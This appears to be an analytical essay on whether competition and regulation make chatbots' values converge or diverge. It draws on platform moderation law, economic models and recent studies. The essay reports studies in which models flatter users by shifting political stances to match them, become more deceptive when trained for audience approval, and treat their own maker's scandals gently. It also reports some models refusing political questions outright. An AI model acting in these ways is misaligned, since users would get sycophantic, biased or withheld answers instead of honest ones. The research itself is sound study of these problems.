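The first reports under the law suggest that they didn't. In six months Twitter received about 265,000 complaints and YouTube 215,000, but Facebook received only 1,704, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*. The German justice ministry blamed Facebook's low number on its complaint form, which was complicated and hard to find. The Counter Extremism Project argues that Facebook preferred to remove posts under its own Community Standards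 because this reduced its risk of liability under NetzDG, and reports that Google and Twitter rejected almost four fifths of complaints. *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, an analysis of the same reports, concludes that the law may have encouraged faster removal but that the reports contain too little information to be sure.

Because Facebook preferred to remove posts under its Community Standards rather than German law, a German complaint could lead to a worldwide removal, though under a rule that already applied to everyone. If Facebook removed the same post under German law, people in Austria could still see it.

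NetzDG had more influence on other governments. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* says that many countries have since adopted similar laws. ITIF's *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025) goes further and warns that European content standards are becoming the international norm. ITIF is a think tank concerned about the burden on American technology companies, and a broader survey of the laws doesn't support its claim.

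Afina, Buchser and colleagues (2024) reviewed 55 laws and proposals from around the world in *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. They found that no single model was prevailing. Of the 55, 71% impose fines, 51% threaten to restrict or block platforms, and 46% set a deadline for removing content. Governments can copy the deadlines and fines from Germany's NetzDG while writing their own lists of forbidden speech. If they do, platforms will differ more between countries.

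The survey also helps explain why platforms comply. About half of the laws require a local office or contact, and 22% include prison terms for employees. A company with staff in the country may therefore put them at risk, as well as its revenue there, if it refuses.

### Worldwide orders from European courts

Some authorities have asked for more than a geoblock. In certain cases, EU law gives people the right to have links about them removed from searches for their name. In 2015 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them from its European versions and hid them from anyone searching in France. It refused to do more, and the CNIL fined it €100,000, as European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) recounts.

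In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law doesn't require Google to remove links worldwide under the right to be forgotten. The court noted that many countries either don't recognise this right or balance privacy against freedom of information differently. Google had to remove the links throughout the EU and at least seriously discourage Europeans from reaching them through foreign versions of its search engine. This standard is realistic because a VPN can get around almost any geoblock.

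IPPT's *Google v CNIL* explains that a national court or regulator can still order worldwide removal where appropriate, because EU law doesn't prohibit it.

Nine days later the same court ruled on a case that the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek had brought against Facebook over illegal comments. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), EU law allows a national court to order Facebook to remove such comments worldwide, within the limits of international law. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the relevant directive set no territorial limit.

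Both judgments leave national courts to decide much of the question of whose rules should apply worldwide. Those courts can choose a European geoblock or a global order, but they seem to choose global orders rarely. Meta's *Global restrictions* page describes such demands as uncommon and says the company pursues every available appeal against them.

The Austrian case also covered comments "equivalent" to the illegal ones. Facebook could be required to remove a reworded insult, but only if the changes were too small to require an independent assessment. That limit makes sense for posts that people copy and slightly alter, but a chatbot might produce the same insult in hundreds of ways, and its developer would have to assess nearly all of them.

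### The same rule in every language

A platform can have the same rules everywhere and still enforce them badly in some places. Meta says on its *Locally Illegal Content, Products, or Services* page that it has the same policies around the world and more than 15,000 reviewers. But a reviewer has to understand Burmese to tell whether a Burmese post is a threat or a joke. Afina and colleagues write that one-size-fits-all platforms have regularly failed to account for local contexts, sometimes with catastrophic results. They cite accusations of serious failures in Myanmar and Somalia and during the Israel–Hamas conflict.

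We can't tell how large the gap between languages is from accusations or from Meta's accuracy figures, because those figures are global averages. If 91% of removals were correct in all but one small language, and that language made up 1% of removals and half of those were wrong, the global figure would still be 90.6%. The figure also leaves out hate speech that moderators missed, because it covers only content that Meta removed.

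The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, which includes Bulgarian but not Burmese or Somali, so the speakers who may need this information most are less likely to get it.

Developers of global models can neglect languages in the same way. Mor-Lan and colleagues found an American bias in other languages, and no developer had to write a rule to produce it. Better testing in those languages might help their speakers more than a separate set of values would.

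### Why an answer is different from a post

Meta's lawyers can read an existing post, compare it with the law and hide it in one country without changing its text. A chatbot's answer doesn't exist until someone asks a question, so the developer has to decide in advance how the chatbot should respond. The developer can also check each answer with a filter, but the filter has to decide in seconds, without a lawyer or a human rights test.

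A chatbot's answers also vary between attempts. ALQST's page is unavailable to everyone in Riyadh, but a chatbot might mention ALQST to one user and not to the next. Meta can count 91 restricted accounts, but OpenAI couldn't count how often its model gave a vaguer answer because of caution it learned in training.

ALQST could protest because Meta told it about the block. If a chatbot stops mentioning ALQST, the group isn't notified, and users don't know what they would otherwise have read. Meta has shown that notices are practical on a large scale. In early 2025, it notified the people who had posted nearly all the content it restricted under local law. But Meta generally doesn't tell users in India, Brazil and five other places which authority asked for a restriction, mainly because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations. OpenAI's promise to mark omissions could conflict with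 the same laws.

The distinction between view blocking and user blocking mostly doesn't matter for a chatbot, because the person who asks for an answer is usually the only one who reads it. It does matter when that person shares the answer. Someone in London could ask a chatbot for a flyer about the Thai king and send it to Bangkok, and a Thai version of the chatbot couldn't stop her. If she posted the flyer on Facebook, the company could hide it from everyone in Thailand.

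Platforms also have a reason to set common rules because people join them to reach each other, which isn't true of chatbots. Platforms' choice of mostly global rules is therefore only weak evidence that AI companies will do the same.

The platforms' experience with legal bans is more relevant. They made most of their local exceptions because governments demanded them, and they had cheaper ways to handle differences in taste. TSPA suggests showing conservative users fewer revealing pictures, or giving people controls such as Google's SafeSearch, which filters explicit results. An AI company could similarly leave taste to user settings and vary its model by country only to comply with legal bans.

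The comparison with AI models is weakest when users can switch providers. A Saudi reader who can't open ALQST's Facebook page can turn to another social network only if ALQST posts there too and that network hasn't blocked it. But many AI models are trained on much the same public information, and she can run some of them on her own computer. A government that persuades one AI company to omit ALQST therefore gains little if a rival's model still mentions it, and much more if rival models all omit the same things.

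## Whether competition makes model values more alike or more different

Rival models could come to omit the same things, even if no government asks for it, because their makers want the same users. The models could also become more different if each maker tries to attract a different group of users. Economists have studied this choice for almost a century by imagining firms that pick a position on a line.

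### Two chatbots on a line

Suppose people's views on caring for elderly parents run from 0 (children should do it at home) to 1 (parents should expect to move into a care home), with the same number of people at every point. Two companies each offer a free chatbot, and everyone uses the one closer to their own view. If the chatbots are at 0.2 and 0.8, each gets half the users. If the company at 0.2 moves to 0.6, it keeps all its users and gains those between 0.5 and 0.7. Its rival can then do better by moving to just below 0.6. They stop only when both are at 0.5, because neither can gain users by moving from there.

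The American economist Harold Hotelling described this pull towards the middle in *Stability in Competition* (1929). This pull doesn't serve users well. If the companies took positions at 0.25 and 0.75 instead, each would still have half the market, and the average user would be half as far from her chatbot's view.

Hotelling thought firms would crowd together even if they also competed on price. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Jaskold Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse showed that they may do the opposite if the cost of a poor match rises steeply. Suppose that cost is t times the square of the distance between a user and her chatbot. If the chatbots are at a and b, with a on the left, the user who can't decide between them is at

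x = (a + b)/2 + (p_b − p_a + q) / (2t(b − a))

where p_a and p_b are the monthly prices. The term q is an addition to the 1979 model. It stands for how much more everyone would pay for the chatbot at a because it is more capable. Everyone to the left of x chooses a.

Suppose t is $20, the chatbots are equally capable, and running them costs nothing. With the chatbots at opposite ends, each company charges $20 and gets half the market. If the left-hand company moves its chatbot to 0.25, its share rises to 54%. But the two chatbots are now closer substitutes, so both companies have to cut prices. The company that moved can charge only $16.25, and its revenue falls by 12%. If both chatbots were in the same place, the companies would undercut each other until neither made any money, so they stay at opposite ends.

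Hotelling's version suits free chatbots, because a company can't undercut a price of zero, while the 1979 version suits paid ones. The fit for free chatbots is imperfect, since a company can still offer more messages a day or fewer advertisements, which works much like a price cut. A company that uses the same model for its free and paid chatbots has to compromise. The pull towards the middle also depends on the number of companies. Four free chatbots would settle in pairs at 0.25 and 0.75, and three would never settle.

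Differences in ability can hide these effects. Suppose two free chatbots are at 0.25 and 0.75, and the one at 0.25 is worth $5 a month more to everyone because it is more capable. It will attract 75% of users, including many who prefer the other's values. If its advantage shrinks to $1, it will attract only 55%. Values therefore decide more people's choices as models become more equal in capability.

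If both companies offered a version at every point on the line, each user would find a perfect match from either company, so the companies would have to compete on price and ability instead of values. Models would then differ greatly between groups of users but hardly at all between providers. A company that foresaw this might choose to offer fewer versions. For instance, OpenAI might not offer a Bulgarian version if doing so would mainly start a price war with a Bulgarian start-up.

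### Newspapers that agree with their readers

In *The Market for News* (2005), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer apply similar reasoning to newspapers. They assume that readers like reports that confirm their beliefs. If all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers will both slant towards it, and competition lowers their prices but doesn't reduce the slant. If readers disagree, each paper targets a different group and can become more extreme than its own readers. Someone who read both papers could still work out a balanced account.

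If chatbot users are like these readers, the effect of competition will depend on whether people within a country agree. Where nearly everyone thinks a disputed province belongs to their country, rival chatbots would all favor that claim, but the same chatbots would favor the opposing claim across the border. On abortion or immigration, where people within a country disagree, rival chatbots would take different sides.

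Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reach a similar conclusion in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) without assuming that readers want flattery. Their readers want the truth but often can't check a report, so they trust sources that fit what they already believe. A newspaper therefore slants its reports toward those beliefs to seem reliable, but it slants less when readers will soon find out what happened. Chatbot users can also check some answers. They can run code to see if it works, and they may learn from the tax office that they were given the wrong date for the end of the tax year. But a user who asks whether to move her mother into a care home will never be told whether the advice was right, so competition does much less to reduce slant in that answer.

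*What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) compared the wording of American daily newspapers with the phrases that Republicans and Democrats used in Congress. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. This suggests that model values might eventually reflect customers' views more than developers' views. But most of those newspapers served one city, while a global chatbot serves people with a much wider range of views.

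### Models that learn from their own users

If a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, its values could follow those of its users without anyone deciding that they should, whereas a newspaper's slant is chosen by an editor. Törnberg and colleagues call this process a "centrifugal alignment spiral" and tested part of it. In this spiral, people choose a model that suits their politics, their ratings push it further in that direction, and it then attracts even more people like them.

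The researchers began with two identical copies of an open-weight model. Simulated users rated each copy's answers to 500 political questions from American surveys, with 50 users for each question. For one copy, 90% of these users were Democrats, and for the other, 90% were Republicans. A simulated Democrat preferred whichever answer had the most support among real Democrats in the surveys. The researchers trained each copy on its own users' preferences and gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. They repeated the procedure five times for each of three models.

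The two copies gave different answers to 12.1% of the new questions for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users chose answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. For any one model, five such results in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

The effect sometimes spread to subjects that weren't in the training. When the researchers removed all the questions on one subject, such as foreign policy, from the training, the Qwen copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of the questions about it, depending on the instructions. Mistral's values shifted reliably in the expected direction mainly on economics and welfare, and GPT-OSS was inconsistent. A developer that trains its model on users' views about taxes might also change the model's views on immigration, but it couldn't predict this from another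 company's experience.

These percentages come from a deliberately extreme test. No major chatbot is known to draw 90% of its audience from one party, and every simulated Democrat held the party's majority view. When the researchers trained Qwen and Mistral more gently, the copies disagreed on only 3% to 4% of the questions. Some of that disagreement may be chance, because two copies trained on the same feedback would also differ slightly. The main experiment did not include such a pair.

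A separate test on an even smaller Qwen model suggests how much chance matters. With separate feedback, the two copies disagreed on 31.9% of the questions. Replacing half of each copy's feedback with ratings from the whole population cut disagreement to 16.9%, and replacing all of it cut disagreement to 3.8%. Most of that 3.8% is probably noise, because both copies had then learned from the same population. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the decline was steady and large.

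A global company pools feedback from all its users by default. Ratings from Bulgaria would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's feedback, while a Bulgarian start-up would get all its ratings from Bulgarians. The two companies' models could therefore diverge in values even if both started from the same open-weight model and neither wanted to localize. Pooling also creates a problem, because the company has to decide how much each group's ratings count. If every rating counts equally, the largest group's preferences prevail, as they did in the newspapers Waldfogel studied.

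### When small differences grow

To see what happens when choosing and training repeat, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models. Half of the users are on the political left and half on the right, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the models all start near the centre. In each round, users tend to choose the model closest to them. A model at position z, whose users' average feedback is f, then moves to

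z + η(f − z) − λz

Here η is how strongly the company trains on its users' feedback, and λ is how strongly something else pulls the model back to the centre. In a real company, a published behaviour specification might have that effect. If a model's audience never changed, the model would settle at η/(η + λ) times the audience's average position. With the simulation's main values (η = 0.05, λ = 0.01), it would move five sixths of the way from the centre to that average. If λ were raised to 0.05, it would move only halfway.

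In the main simulation, the models' values moved apart and their audiences separated. A model that started slightly to the left of its rivals nearly always ended up well to the left of them, although no company had chosen that position. When the feedback was shuffled so that models learned from random users instead of their own, nearly all of the separation disappeared. The separation was larger when users were loyal to the model they had chosen before.

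But the simulation depends on how much users care about political fit, the sensitivity α that the choice experiment could not pin down. For small differences between models, the equations imply that a gap will grow only if

α × (users' average distance from the centre) > 1 + λ/η

The average distance in the simulated population is about 0.41, so the gap between models grows only if α exceeds roughly 2.9. The main simulation sets α to 4. An α of 2 fits the choice experiment equally well, but the gap would then shrink, at least without loyalty. The experiment is therefore compatible with models becoming either more different or more alike.

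The researchers also acknowledge that the choice experiment used existing chatbots, so nobody has shown that users would notice the changes the partisan training produced and choose between the two copies because of them. They suggest testing this by letting people choose between the copies without knowing which is which. If most people can't tell the copies apart, the spiral won't start.

### One model that adapts to each user

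A company could give each person answers that suit them, instead of offering everyone a compromise or making national versions. ChatGPT's memory already does this slightly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested the effect on a larger scale, putting six models through 7,500 scripted conversations. The simulated user chatted about a topic, revealed a political identity, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges recorded whether the model took a position and scored that position from 0 to 10. On abortion, for example, 10 means legal in all cases.

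GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers. It averaged 8.4 with the users it agreed with most and 4.8 with strong conservatives. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused about three quarters of the time. When it answered, it averaged 0.1 with strong conservatives and more than 8 with some other users. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, refused everyone.

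The models can adapt much more than this. All six readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But on climate change, four models' answers to firm sceptics and firm believers differed by less than 0.2 points, and every model condemned Nazism regardless of who asked. Timoneda concludes that developers choose to restrain models on politics, rather than the restraint being a limit on what a model can do. It could also be an unplanned result of training.

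A model that adapts to each user could give a devout pensioner and a graduate in Sofia advice that suits each of them, without the company having to define the average Bulgarian, as it would for a national version. The company would still have to test the model with many kinds of user, because a test with one neutral account would miss most of the variation.

A personalized chatbot would not satisfy a government that wants one official line, since it would agree with dissidents too. It could also mislead people who want advice rather than approval. For example, a woman who says that good daughters look after their mothers at home may be hoping to hear that she is allowed to stop. Users also can't see what a personalized chatbot tells their neighbours, whereas a national version applies to everyone in the country, so people can compare answers and complain.

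Training a model to adapt its answers to individual users works better on some models than others. Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of each model on balanced feedback from users who stated their party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the new questions, while Qwen did so for 3% to 4%. Mistral had changed least in the main experiment and Qwen most. Adapting to individuals may therefore partly replace drifting towards an audience, but with one run per model, this is only a possibility.

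If this is right, rival chatbots could become more alike on average while each becomes less consistent. Average scores are a poor guide to this because a chatbot that refuses to answer anyone and one that agrees with users on both sides can both score 5 out of 10.

### Whether competition gives users what they want

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can serve users even if every company has its own agenda. They give the example of a doctor who consults AI models owned by drug companies. Each model wants patients to recover but also favours its owner's drugs. If every relevant company has a model, these biases cancel out, and the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's.

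The general condition is that some weighted blend of the companies' aims comes close to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U_i(a, y) be its value to company i. There must be weights w_i, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts, where ε is a small error. No single company has to share the user's aims. If the condition holds and she tries all the models before choosing the best one for her, she does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned model. An equilibrium is a situation in which no company can gain by changing its model alone. The reason is that if she were doing badly, at least one company would gain by offering her something better.

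The result depends on the weights not being negative, because a blend can then cancel opposite biases but not a bias that every company shares. For example, if no gym had a model, the drug companies' models would all favour drugs over exercise. The same could be true of values. If the companies' aims lean as uniformly secular as the answers that Zhang and colleagues collected, competition won't produce good religious advice, however fierce it is, unless someone with different aims enters the market.

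The theory also assumes that the user knows how useful each model will be to her on average. That may be realistic for a hospital that runs a trial before signing a contract, but it is less so for someone who asks for advice about her mother a few times in her life and stays with the chatbot that stores her past conversations.

A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the theory to many users who want different things. It compares companies that can treat each user separately with companies that must offer everyone the same model. The main condition is that a company's overall interests are the sum of its interests in each user, and that a blend of the companies' interests in any one user matches what that user wants. Under this condition, competition with personalization gives every user nearly the benefit of an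 aligned model, but competition can fail completely when each company offers a single public model.

Suppose one company would gain less from giving a Londoner a frank answer than it would lose from giving the same answer to a Saudi, and a second company is in the opposite position. If each must publish a single model, both do better by staying vague, and neither reader learns anything. If they can treat the readers differently, the first is frank with the Londoner and the second with the Saudi. The sequel also proves that a new user can't spoil the result for existing users when companies personalize, but can when they don't. A company that enters a country with strict laws might therefore make its single model vaguer for everyone, which resembles what the Oversight Board saw in its tests from Australia.

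This is the best theoretical argument for treating users differently, which local versions do crudely. But it holds only if someone gains from being frank with the Saudi reader. If every company with business in Saudi Arabia fears the same regulator, no one does, and personalization just makes it easier to keep her uninformed. Five social media companies, for example, restricted accounts in the kingdom at the government's request.

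Collina and colleagues checked how well their conditions fit American survey data, treating demographic groups as users and existing models as companies. Blends of several models matched each group's answers much better than the best single model, and adding models improved the match, though some groups remained harder to match. The condition that protects users without personalization fit less well, with errors 30% to 40% larger. The models in this test were not competing for users, so the results show only that models might vary enough for competition to work.

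### When the audience can't check

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that competition for approval can make models worse. The researchers trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained each model on the messages the majority had chosen.

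The audience preferred the trained Qwen's social media posts to the original model's 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. It preferred the trained Llama's campaign statements 54.9% of the time. Populist rhetoric appeared in 25% of them, up from 23%, and disinformation in 6.4%, up from 5.1%. Harmful behaviour increased in most comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

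The increases are less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. Its headline figures for sales and elections combine gains and harms from models trained in different ways. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media amounts to about three percentage points, and Llama's disinformation fell in the same test while its posts became more popular. But real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gains in popularity were not limited to the simulated audience.

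These results don't contradict the theory. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the user chooses a model by how well her decisions turn out, whereas El and Zou's audience chose a message by how much they liked it, without checking it against the facts. Competition can therefore improve a chatbot's tax advice but worsen its account of a protest, because people are more likely to discover mistakes in the tax advice. Competition could also make rival models more alike, if the same flattering or inflammatory style wins over every audience.

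### Six models in one election

The best recent measurement of how alike the models are comes from *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's parliamentary election in September. The tasks covered 107 proposals, most of them from popular voting guides, and 77 kinds of text, such as speeches and opinion pieces. An AI classifier scored each text from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to 2 (entirely in favour).

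| Model | Average correlation with the other five | Average distance from the other five | Proposals with mostly neutral texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.24 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.26 | 11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22 |
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.43 | 77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 9 |

Two American models, a Chinese one and a French one had very similar profiles. ChatGPT ranked the proposals in much the same way but wrote more neutrally. Only Grok favoured different proposals. It scored 1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero. It also leaned against a third legal gender (−0.46, compared with 0.83 for the others). A Swedish user would notice a bigger change when switching from Claude to Grok than from Claude to DeepSeek.

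Some of the similarity may come from the prompts. Even the neutral ones asked for texts such as an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and no model wrote mostly against any proposal. The researchers have also not finished checking the classifier against human readers.

The comparison with political parties is even weaker. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but Bruinsma and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between a model's distances to the parties. Even significant differences would be weak evidence of a model's political leaning, because each party's position on a proposal was scored as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote perfectly neutral texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party and closest to the one with the mildest positions. The models' distances from the Social Democrats were all about 1.5, which is within that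 range.

Models can seem alike on a broad questionnaire and still disagree about a particular law. Timoneda cites one study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates in 48 real Swiss referendums. Wightman and colleagues, by contrast, found Claude and GPT-5.5 far apart.

### The influence of the maker

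Some models favour their own developer, which competition alone would give them no reason to do. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 damaging news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more gently than other companies' models did. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models had the strongest bias, about 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always favouring their maker and always criticizing everyone else.

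Few customers would ask for this bias, but competition has not removed it, perhaps because it is too small to notice in a single conversation. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the companies intended it. Competition also handles this kind of bias best, because a user who wants a frank account of a scandal at OpenAI can ask Gemini, just as the doctor can consult a rival drug company's model.

Finke and Casper also cite Buyl and colleagues, who found that creators' ideology partly explains political differences between models. The Swedish results are compatible with this if creators mostly influence models' answers on particular subjects. For example, DeepSeek can resemble Claude on Swedish taxes but differ sharply from it on Taiwan.

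A company's model can change quickly, as Grok did in 2026. Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February with Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same users, but it still agreed with conservatives. If refusals count as neutral, the overall average fell only from 5.1 to 4.7. xAI has said it wants a less progressive chatbot, so the change may be deliberate, or it may be a side effect of other training. Either way, Grok moved further from its competitors than a study of averages would have detected.

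### Closer in ability

The leading models are converging in ability. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied 422 models on LM Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-best fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For every ten points further a model trailed the leader in a category such as mathematics, the developer's next release gained almost five more points.

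The models did not become interchangeable. Some developers kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses throughout, which Raman and colleagues attribute to comparative advantage. A company that finds it cheaper to improve coding than creative writing may keep specializing in coding, even if everyone competes on the same leaderboard. Usage on OpenRouter also became less concentrated. It was equivalent to an even split among 2.7 times as many developers in August 2026 as in January 2025.

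None of these ratings measures values directly, and a model can catch up in mathematics without changing how it answers questions about divorce. But a public leaderboard could make values more alike, because it works rather like pooled feedback. If every developer trains its models to please the same voters, the models may all learn the same tone and the same caution about politics. More equal ability tends to make values more different, since it leaves users freer to choose a chatbot for its values.

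### Different providers or different markets

The Swedish study compares providers within one country, so it can't show whether a provider treats countries differently. To test that, researchers have to hold the provider constant. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. That gap is probably larger than the gap between most chatbots on the same subject. The language difference also affected Russian speakers everywhere, including those in Riga and Berlin.

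Differences between providers and differences between one provider's versions in different countries can move in opposite directions. If every large company adopts the same restrictions in Saudi Arabia, providers become more alike there, while each becomes less consistent between countries. If every company keeps one global model but xAI moves its model to the right, providers become less alike, while each stays consistent between countries. A user in Riyadh who wants another opinion needs providers to differ in her own country. Differences between a model's Riyadh and London versions help her only if she can reach the London version.

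A proper test of convergence would repeat the same value questions every year, with the same scripts, for several providers and from several countries. Raman and colleagues have two and a half years of data, but on ability rather than values. The Swedish study covers six providers on a single date. Timoneda has two dates for one provider, and only because he had saved the earlier conversations. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can test it further.
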